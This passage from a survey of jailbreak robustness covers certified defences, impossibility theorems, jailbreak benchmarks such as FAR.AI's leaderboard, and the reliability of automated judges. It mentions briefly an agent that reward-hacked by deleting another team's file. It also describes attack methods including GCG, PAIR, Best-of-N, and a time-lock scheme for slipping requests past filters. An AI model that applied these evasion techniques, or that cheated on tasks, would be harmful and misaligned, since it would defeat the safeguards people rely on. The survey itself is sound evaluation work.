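Recent work has relaxed some of the assumptions. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a set number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attack success rates decline gradually as more characters change, and replaces the certificate with a probabilistic guarantee fitted to the measured decline. The new guarantee is more believable for the attacks measured, but a new attack's success rate could decline more slowly. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for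 LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify robustness to a limited number of changed tokens and train the model to cope with missing text. They report that the ASR of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. The proof covers only the limit on changed tokens, and the 1.2% was measured on particular attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general, and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certification to whole conversations.

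How much these guarantees matter depends on whether real attacks meet their assumptions. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources and written in fluent language with no removable suffix, and tested them on six open-weight models. The average ASR was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check, and erasing 50% of the prompt worked no better than erasing 10%. Small differences in this study deserve little weight, because one model's ASR rose from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check, which can only block prompts. That rise suggests noise in the replies or the grading. The unchanged result at every erasure depth is more informative, and the theorem would predict it, since erasing the end of a prompt helps only if the attack is there.

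### Behaviour that training makes rare

Other theorists try to prove that complete robustness is out of reach. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

Because its training data came from many sources, a model can always be written as some mixture of *P₋*, which produces badly behaved text, and *P₊*, which produces well-behaved text. The weight of *P₋* before any prompt is *α*, which alignment training makes tiny. The demanding assumption is that the two sources stay distinguishable. However much text has come before it, a sentence drawn from *P₋* must be more probable under *P₋* than under *P₊*, on average by a factor of about *e^β*. *P₋* must also keep producing badly behaved text after any prompt.

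The proof works like Bayes's rule. A prompt is evidence about which source the text comes from, and the model continues it accordingly. After *n* sentences typical of the bad source, the odds in its favour are roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \, e^{\beta n}$$

Let *α* be one in a billion and *β* be 5, which is within the range the researchers estimated for Llama models. Each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by about 148, so after five sentences they are about 72 to 1. Because the growth is exponential, extra training adds little protection. Making the behaviour another thousand times rarer lengthens the required prompt by about 1.4 sentences, as does sampling a thousand replies and showing only the best one. A fixed system prompt protects more, because the prompt length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the system prompt's length.

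Nobody can extract *P₋* from a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and used its output as prompts for the normal chat version. They estimated that the chat model would switch after about three sentences, and it did. This is decent evidence of the mechanism for a mild behaviour in an old model, but much weaker evidence for dangerous expertise. An attacker who already had a model that wrote competent weapons instructions would not need to jailbreak another one, although a weaker model with the right manner might be enough to jailbreak a stronger one.

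The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour entirely, because *α* is then zero. It also does not apply if the sources stop being distinguishable, which developers can influence through the training data. If the data contain many conversations in which a user writes badly behaved text and the assistant still declines, such text from a user is no longer strong evidence for the bad source. Wolf and colleagues prove that earlier refusals in a conversation force the attacker to write more.

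### Filters weaker than the model

Filters outside the model also have provable limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that run much faster than the model, cannot see its internals and must let ordinary prompts through. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

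Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. The usual version asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, must square a number *t* times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution. A program that writes harmless prompts makes random choices between words, and the attacker substitutes the encrypted message, which looks random, for those choices. The resulting prompt is statistically ordinary. The model has time to recover the choices, solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter does not.

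The researchers built this model to misbehave, and no company sells one like it. Ball and colleagues concede that it is contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking flaws in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a supposedly theoretical weakness in Ethereum contracts. The objection that the model is contrived is now much weaker for prompt filters, because *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports the same kind of gap in unmodified commercial systems.

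The result is still narrower than its title suggests. A probe that reads the model's activations is not an external filter, so the theorem does not rule it out. A disguised request for a recipe also still produces a recipe, which an output filter can read. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, even ones more powerful than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise in the output. They accept that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such filter, which searched replies for a known list of secrets and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. That filter only had to check for exact matches against a finite list. No such list exists for dangerous biology, and even for secrets a literal search covers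 only the forms on the list.

### Existence and cost

Some impossibility results rule out little more than perfect defenses. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) derives limits on output filters from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). No filter can correctly judge every output under a policy that depends on what a piece of code would eventually do. A filter can still avoid every harmful output by blocking all doubtful cases, but this leads to over-refusal, and the paper notes that the blocked possibilities may be needed for safety.

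*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) extends the impossibility results to the model's own parameters. It treats the network as a very smooth (analytic) function. If two analytic functions on a connected domain agree throughout any small region, they agree everywhere. A single network therefore cannot follow one rule exactly on harmful prompts and a different rule exactly on harmless ones, because the two rules would have to be the same. This argument depends almost entirely on the word "exactly", since an analytic function can closely approximate different rules in different regions. The S-shaped curve, for example, is analytic and stays very close to 0 on one side and very close to 1 on the other.

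A theorem can prove that a jailbreak exists without showing how hard it is to find. Wolf and colleagues bound the length of a working prompt, but even a short prompt can be very hard to find for someone who can't sample from the bad source. Nasr and colleagues gave ciphers as an example of systems that are secure because breaking them takes too long. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that a cipher can be perfectly secret only if its key is at least as long as the message, and nearly every cipher in use has a shorter key.

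Like a good cipher, a safeguard for a language model could be imperfect but adequate. But the case for a good cipher rests on problems that mathematicians have tried for years to solve quickly, without success, and none of the theorems above offers anything comparable for jailbreaks. They set no minimum on the effort needed to find one, so any estimate of that effort has to come from people attacking the system.

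## Tests with fixed sets of attacks

The easiest way to estimate how hard a model is to break is to prepare the attacks in advance and send the same ones to every model. Such a static benchmark needs a list of harmful requests, a set of attacks to disguise them, and a judge, usually another AI system, that decides which replies count as harmful. Testers report the success rate either per attempt or as the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds.

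Every model faces the same attacks, so models are easy to compare and the test is easy to repeat. But the result covers only those attacks.

### The early benchmarks

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their automated attack in 2023, does not sort its requests into categories. In 2024, HarmBench sorted its requests into seven categories, and JailbreakBench used ten, modelled on OpenAI's usage policies. HarmBench has 400 text requests, 100 of them about copyright, so a model that reproduced every protected text and refused everything else would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 25%. The same model could score zero on JailbreakBench, which has no copyright category. JailbreakBench does have a category for professional advice, such as tailored medical or legal advice, which HarmBench lacks.

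HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, combined several older tests and reused HarmBench's requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a page of results for 81 models, HELM Safety sends each request with no attack and grades the replies with its own classifier. The original test applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. Both results are called a "HarmBench score", but HELM's version tests only whether a model refuses when asked plainly.

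HELM Safety measures over-refusal with XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. The lab lists both HarmBench and XSTest as saturated, which usually means that most models now score too well for a test to distinguish between them. Scale AI retired *Adversarial Robustness*, its test of 1,000 human-written prompts, in January 2025.

### How FAR.AI builds its attacks

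FAR.AI published a much larger static test in July 2026. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, the organisation collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are framings that carry the harmful request, such as role-play or a document to complete. Another 21 strengthen a framing, for example by claiming false authority. A further 17 encode the request, translate it or convert it to an image, and the last 6 are prewritten follow-up messages.

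These techniques can form more than 10^8 valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work. Both sets cover the 23 framings roughly evenly, which kept the red-teamer from using a favourite framing for all 500.

The 360 harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly, and the other half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the stated purpose. FAR.AI gives the example of someone asking how to get a gun in order to shoot a crowd. This would not qualify for the technical half, because without the stated purpose it is an ordinary question about getting a gun. The distinction matters for scoring because an attack that only turns a harmful request into an innocent one has not bypassed the model's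 safeguards.

Running every combination on every request would take 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI used three stages instead, and treated each domain separately:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, which makes it a universal jailbreak |

The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model, and most combinations go no further. A reply counts as a success only if three automated graders find that it complies, stays on topic, and contains at least half of the harmful elements listed for that request. In a check against human labels, the graders missed about 24% of real successes and rarely counted a failure as a success, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

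### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many tries. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. But the random and expert-guided attacks tended to succeed against the same models and domains. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems to be a good way to find weak domains but a poor way to measure how weak they are.

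FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also sent the requests with no attack and recorded how many the provider's systems rejected before the model produced any text. Google's systems rejected at least 97% of the biology requests but almost none in the other four domains, where all of Gemini's universal jailbreaks were. This fits the view that an extra layer of filtering makes a large difference, but doesn't prove it. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry, even though OpenAI's systems rejected fewer than 3% of the plain chemistry requests before the model produced any text. Other layers, such as refusal training or output filters, must have stopped the rest.

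A new version of a model can also improve in one domain without improving in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, older models from the two stronger developers, had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

The requests were all harmful, so the test could not detect over-refusal. Anthropic's systems rejected every plain request in all five domains before Claude Fable 5 produced any text. This was correct, but a system that rejected every chemistry question would have done equally well.

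### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI's headline costs per universal jailbreak are about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Appendix B of the *AI Security Leaderboard* defines these as averages, the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that the random search cost roughly $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the appendix also works out the expected cost for an attacker who screens candidates before testing them in full and stops at the first success:

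$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of an attempt, *K₁* is the number of requests in the screen (8), and *K* is the number in the full test (103). *s̄* is the average chance of passing the screen, *|V|* is the number of candidates in the pool, and *w_v* is the estimated chance that candidate *v* passes both tests. *R* is at least 1 and rises when the successful candidates resemble one another.

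In a hypothetical search, each attempt costs 2 cents and a tenth of the candidates pass the screen. Each candidate then needs 17.5 attempts on average, which cost 35 cents. If one candidate in 50 passes both tests, the search costs $17.50. If the successes overlap enough to make *R* equal to 2, the cost doubles to $35.

For the real models, this method gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The choice of method also affects which domain looks weakest. Using the simple average, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain and calls this the model's weakest domain. The modelled attacker would pay $206 there, more than in any of the other three domains with a successful attack. When FAR.AI varied the settings of its attacker model, the order of the four AI models never changed, so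 the ranking of models is much more reliable than the ranking of domains or any single price.

The announcement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. This is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in just one domain and records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The $58 is better read as the average cost of developing an attack that works reliably in at least one domain.

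### What zero successes can show

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of successes is zero and a simple average would require dividing by it. A test with no successes still carries some information. Suppose that a share *p* of all valid combinations were universal jailbreaks. The chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If the true share were higher, a result of zero would have had less than a 5% chance, so the test puts the share below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* random trials with no success.

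The 0.3% limit still allows for over 300,000 universal jailbreaks, because there are more than 10^8 possible combinations. It applies only to combinations drawn in the same way from the same 67 techniques, and only to attacks that the graders would recognise. It does not cover other techniques or attackers who search more cleverly.

The expert's 500 combinations should not be added to the total to claim 1,500 random trials, because the expert did not choose them at random. Their failure against the two stronger models is still useful evidence. A failed attack may simply be faulty, but most of these 500 worked on Grok 4.5 and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Withstanding them is better evidence of robustness than withstanding attacks that nobody has seen succeed.

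FAR.AI uses the rule of three to calculate its lower bound on cost. When no candidate works, it sets the sum *Σw_v* in the formula to about 3, as though three candidates in the pool had worked. FAR.AI concludes with 95% confidence that an attacker using this method would have to spend at least $14,200, if a universal jailbreak exists. The bound depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had tested ten times as many random candidates without a success, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same model.

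The bound is also the same for Claude Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it cannot show which model is harder to break. It does support the claim that costs differ by more than a hundredfold, since $14,200 is about 245 times $58. An attacker with a better method might still pay much less.

### A minimum standard

The research organisation GovAI points out in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the *AI Security Leaderboard*, is a deliberately modest attempt to address this. It asks developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques can reliably elicit operational help with mass-casualty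 weapons or cyberattacks.

FAR.AI chose attacks that require few resources, are mostly public, and are already stopped by defences that other developers run. A developer whose model fails this standard therefore can't claim that the problem is unsolved. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed by a wide margin, and an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so small errors in the count would not change that result.

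Passing shows much less, partly because FAR.AI excluded every dynamic attack. Searching against the live model across the whole test would have cost too much. FAR.AI acknowledges that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall. Its head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is not the hardest possible test. The standard also leaves out other kinds of misuse and failures that involve no misuse. The testers used ordinary chat requests and did not test models working as agents. They applied at most one encoding or similar transformation to each request, because models often cannot read text that has gone through several.

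The 75% threshold also excludes near misses. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would be very useful to a criminal but would not count as a universal jailbreak. The graders make this worse by missing real successes, particularly in biology, where they missed a third of them.

FAR.AI acknowledges other limitations. Its outside experts disagreed about whether some chemistry and explosives requests were unambiguously harmful, since the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses. The researchers respond that the models almost always classified these requests as harmful. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct or would give an attacker real help, so a universal jailbreak here means a way to get detailed, relevant answers, some of which may be wrong. The costs leave out the time and skill needed to build FAR.AI's toolkit.

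The published results cover models available in mid-July 2026, but not the newer ones OpenAI and Google have released since. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release.

### Two trackers from December 2026

Two other organisations launched public comparisons on 1 December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, covers 17 benchmarks, including one for chemical and one for biological misuse. Both use jailbreaks that consist of a single message or a longer conversation, and measure the chance that one attempt breaks the model. Gray Swan gets attacks from public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. It keeps the benchmark items private so that developers cannot train on them.

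| Model | Chemical misuse: breaks per attempt | Biological misuse: breaks per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A model can score 2.9% on Gray Swan's measure and still have no universal jailbreak, because Gray Swan measures how often attacks from a varied collection succeed on average, whereas FAR.AI looks for one attack that works on most requests. FAR.AI's measure is closer to the risk from someone who wants a single reusable tool. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% break rate would give an attacker about a one in four chance of at least one success in ten tries.

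All three models were slightly weaker in biology than in chemistry, while FAR.AI found the reverse for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models, requests and attacks all differ, but they are a good reason not to merge scores from different benchmarks.

The tracker also tests for reward hacking, which is cheating by an agent to complete a task. Faisal (2026) describes the test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The test is useful, but it doesn't measure adversarial alignment because no attacker is involved.

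The other new comparison is the Safety Index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The index combines the firm's versions of four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. One of the public tests, *FORTRESS* (2025), pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart. Experts also wrote four to seven questions for each adversarial prompt, so that a judge can assess the reply against specific criteria rather than a general impression of harm.

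FAR.AI does not measure over-refusal, and Gray Swan's two misuse scores count only breaks, so refusing harmless questions cannot worsen those scores. Artificial Analysis includes over-refusal in its score, which is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. The share of harmful requests refused gets more weight.

Suppose harmful requests count double in the average. A model that refuses everything then scores 67 out of 100. A model scores 90 if it refuses every harmful request but answers only 70% of the harmless ones, or if it answers every harmless request but refuses only 85% of the harmful ones. A biosecurity official might prefer the model that refuses every harmful request, and a hospital the one that answers every harmless request, so anyone using the index should look at both rates as well as the combined score.

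Artificial Analysis restricts the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias. This avoids much of the disagreement over categories that made the early benchmarks hard to compare. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The local setup is realistic because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. However, a gap in results between the two groups may reflect the classifiers more than the models' training.

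### What a fixed set misses

A public test becomes less useful as developers train on it. Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, can be accidental, since AdvBench and HarmBench have been on the internet for years. A model that has learned to refuse those requests scores higher but may not resist new ones. Keeping test items private reduces this problem, but outsiders then have to trust the testers because they cannot inspect the requests or repeat the test.

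Developers also block known attacks, so FAR.AI expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly and wrote new versions based on the same ideas. If an old attack fails, that may show only that the developer has seen it. Old attacks are still worth running to check whether developers have blocked them, because some have not. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

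A hosted model's safeguards can change after testing even when its name does not, so a score from its launch may no longer describe the service people are using. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, SecureBio (2026) repeatedly ran a fixed set of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

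The most serious omission is an attacker who adapts to the model's responses. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with iterative conversations on 15 models. The success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.74% with single messages and 24.68% with iterative attacks, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 2.19% to 11.16%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but it also found that three Amazon Nova models were easier to break with single messages. A low success rate with single messages therefore cannot replace a test in which the attacker reads the refusal and tries something else.

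## Whether the graders can be trusted

An automated attack can produce thousands of replies, far more than people have time to read. Testers therefore rely on an automated judge, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. An inaccurate judge can make an attack look stronger, or a model look safer, than it is.

### How judges score a reply

The earliest judges searched each reply for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counted everything else as a successful attack. This string matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is crude. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model's output was instead a warning to parents to keep detergent away from children. It contained no stock refusal, so string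 matching scored it as a jailbreak.

Other researchers reused classifiers built to detect toxic text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that these classifiers don't measure whether a jailbreak succeeded, since a reply can be toxic without answering the request, and a harmful answer can use neutral language.

Most current judges are AI models that read the request and the reply. Some are classifiers trained for this one task, such as the one released with HarmBench. Others, known as language-model judges, are general chat models given written grading instructions. The instructions may call for a single verdict or divide the grading into steps. JADES, for example, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

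### Precision and recall

A judge can flag a harmless reply (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of harmful replies flagged, *FP* the number of harmless replies flagged, and *FN* the number of harmful replies missed. Human labels serve as the ground truth. Low precision inflates the measured ASR, and low recall deflates it.

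*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on the same 596 replies, each labelled by three people. About 45% of the replies were harmful by majority vote. The last column of the table is calculated from that share and each judge's precision and recall.

| Judge | Type | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
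| Phi-3.5-mini | Language model | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Language model | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Language model | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier flagged too many replies, and the language models missed many that they should have flagged. Depending on the grader, an attack paper could have reported a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53% for the same replies.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to language-model judges. All three were small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions. The replies also came from the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate their classifier. Mu ran five published judging methods on a larger, 27-billion-parameter model and got much better results. JADES matched human labels on 92% of one set of replies and 95% of another, ahead of the HarmBench classifier on both. Only the first set came from the developers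 of JADES, which may have helped it there. Methods based on a single overall verdict did worse than more structured ones.

Gao also tested whether harmless additions to a harmful reply could change a verdict. Putting one sentence of refusal before the unchanged harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the language models' correct detections. Such additions almost never changed the classifier's verdict. A model that apologises before complying could therefore look safe to one judge and unsafe to another. But when Gao used the classifier's weights to search for a suffix that would fool it, 21 of 30 confident detections flipped.

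### Correcting a success rate

Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 60%, and human reviewers find that the judge's precision is 0.5. For every 100 replies, one per request, the judge flagged 60, but only 30 of those were harmful. The corrected ASR is 60% × 0.5 = 30%.

Multiplying by precision removes the false positives but does not restore the harmful replies that the judge missed. The full correction is

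$$\text{true ASR} = \text{reported ASR} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If the judge in the example had a recall of 0.75, the true figure would be 40%. In Gao's data, multiplying by precision lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying by precision lowers an ASR that was already far too low, and the result must also be divided by recall to reach 45%.

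Precision also changes with the share of replies that are harmful, so a figure from one sample may be badly wrong for another. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in Gao's sample. With the same error rates on 1,000 replies, only 50 of them harmful, it would flag about 49 harmful replies and 152 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 84% to 24%. Most attempts against a well-defended model fail, so a judge's precision is likely to be lowest when testing such models.

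### *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on replies produced by real attacks. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open models: Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attacks:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request repeatedly.
- GCG is the search for a suffix that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023.
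- GCG-REINFORCE runs the same kind of search but uses a judge's scores to guide it.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after seeing each reply.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request, draws up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one most likely to be harmful.

GCG-REINFORCE and Best-of-N can succeed by exploiting the judge's mistakes, although neither was designed to do so. GCG-REINFORCE optimizes for whatever the judge scores highly, and Best-of-N gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake.

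People then labelled 6,642 replies on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. They scored compliance, so malicious code that would not run still counted. Even by this generous standard, only 1,437 of the replies were harmful, or 21.6%, and 5,205 were harmless, or 78.4%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

The researchers describe three ways in which such replies differ from the ones developers use to validate judges. Attacks distort the text of a reply (attack shift), each target model has its own style (model shift), and some subjects are harder to judge than others (data shift). For example, subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence.

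The accuracy test used 2,746 replies, selected so that half were harmful and half harmless for every pairing of model and attack. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. On average, the four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) did only slightly better than that. On replies to direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier was right for 45% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma.

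Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict did not solve the problem. The researchers measured, without using any threshold, how often a judge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, this happened 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining the judges did not help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

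These errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack.

### What the selection does to the result

The researchers labelled only replies that another judge, the trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Labelling every reply would have spent most of the budget on obvious refusals. But this selection makes the near-chance accuracy much less surprising.

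The result is good evidence that judges cannot reliably check one another's positive verdicts, but it does not show that they are right only half the time on ordinary output. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag every reply in the balanced set and score exactly 50%, even if it were right about 99% of all the replies that the attacks produced. The four judges do not copy StrongREJECT, but they probably share some of its mistakes, and StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the set.

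The selection also excludes every harmful reply that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot measure how many successful attacks judges overlook in total. It may also explain why human ratings of harm did not rise as the attacks continued to optimise. The researchers acknowledge that the filter had already removed most refusals from the early stages.

Judges do much better on less selected samples. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges that had scored near chance, agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. All five of its errors were false positives. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, also found that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe.

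Judges can do better than guessing even when the replies include no refusals. The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT did well on the second set of replies in Mu's comparison, which contained none. Those replies all came from GPT-4o mini and had not been selected for having fooled a judge. The poor results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are therefore probably due more to its filter, and perhaps to its distorted replies, than to the absence of easy cases. The finding applies most directly to attacks that search through many replies for one that a judge will flag, since they select replies in the same way.

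### One false alarm in a thousand

The formula for repeated attempts applies to a judge's mistakes as well as to an attacker's successes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. The chance that the judge flags at least one of 1,000 independent replies is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Best-of-N may draw 10,000 replies, and with that many a false alarm is almost certain. If one flagged reply counts as a success, the tester will report that the attack broke a model that never failed. Few judges are as accurate as this one. The lowest false-positive rate that Mu measured on the set that included refusals was 5.8%. At that rate, 50 independent replies give a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

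How testers combine scores can reduce or increase the effect of a judge's mistakes. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) draws ten replies to each prompt and calculates both the average score, called strength, and the highest score, called success. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. The highest score is the right measure when an attacker needs only one good answer, but a single mistake by the judge can determine it.

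*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge has a precision of 0.5 and its errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five flagged replies is harmful. The errors often won't be independent, because a request that leads the judge to a wrong verdict once may do so every time. For a small set of requests, having a person read the flagged replies is safer.

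False alarms affect FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks much less, because an attack has to succeed on 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. The *AI Security Leaderboard* puts its graders' false-positive rate at 2.3%, which would produce fewer than two mistaken successes in 72 attempts. Missed successes matter more. If the graders' 24% miss rate applied to every domain and attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to appear to work on 75%.

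### Working backwards from the reply

Davis and colleagues compared three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters as judges, giving each the same instructions. The reported ASR of an improved version of GCG was 6% with Qwen 3.5, 10% with Ministral 3 and 88% with Gemma 4. Part of this gap may come from the attack itself, because each judge also guided its own run, so the three judges scored different replies.

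The proposed remedy is the semantic reconstruction game. A language model sees only the reply and writes the request that the reply would answer. In a second call, the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks whichever matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons. In the detergent example, the reconstruction would be something like a request for safety advice, which doesn't match the original.

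With this procedure, the three models' figures for the same attack lay between 36% and 48%. The method also had the lowest average error of those tested on two sets of human-labelled replies. But it is conservative, and it missed many real jailbreaks whose replies did not reveal enough to reconstruct the request. On replies that people had labelled as substantive compliance, its average error was 0.43, where 1 means always wrong, compared with 0.62 for a plain language-model judge.

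A cautious grader misses some jailbreaks. This makes someone announcing a new attack less likely to overstate its success, but it also makes a model look safer than it is when a developer is testing a safeguard. Davis and colleagues advise against using their method alone to certify a model as safe.

### Scoring usefulness

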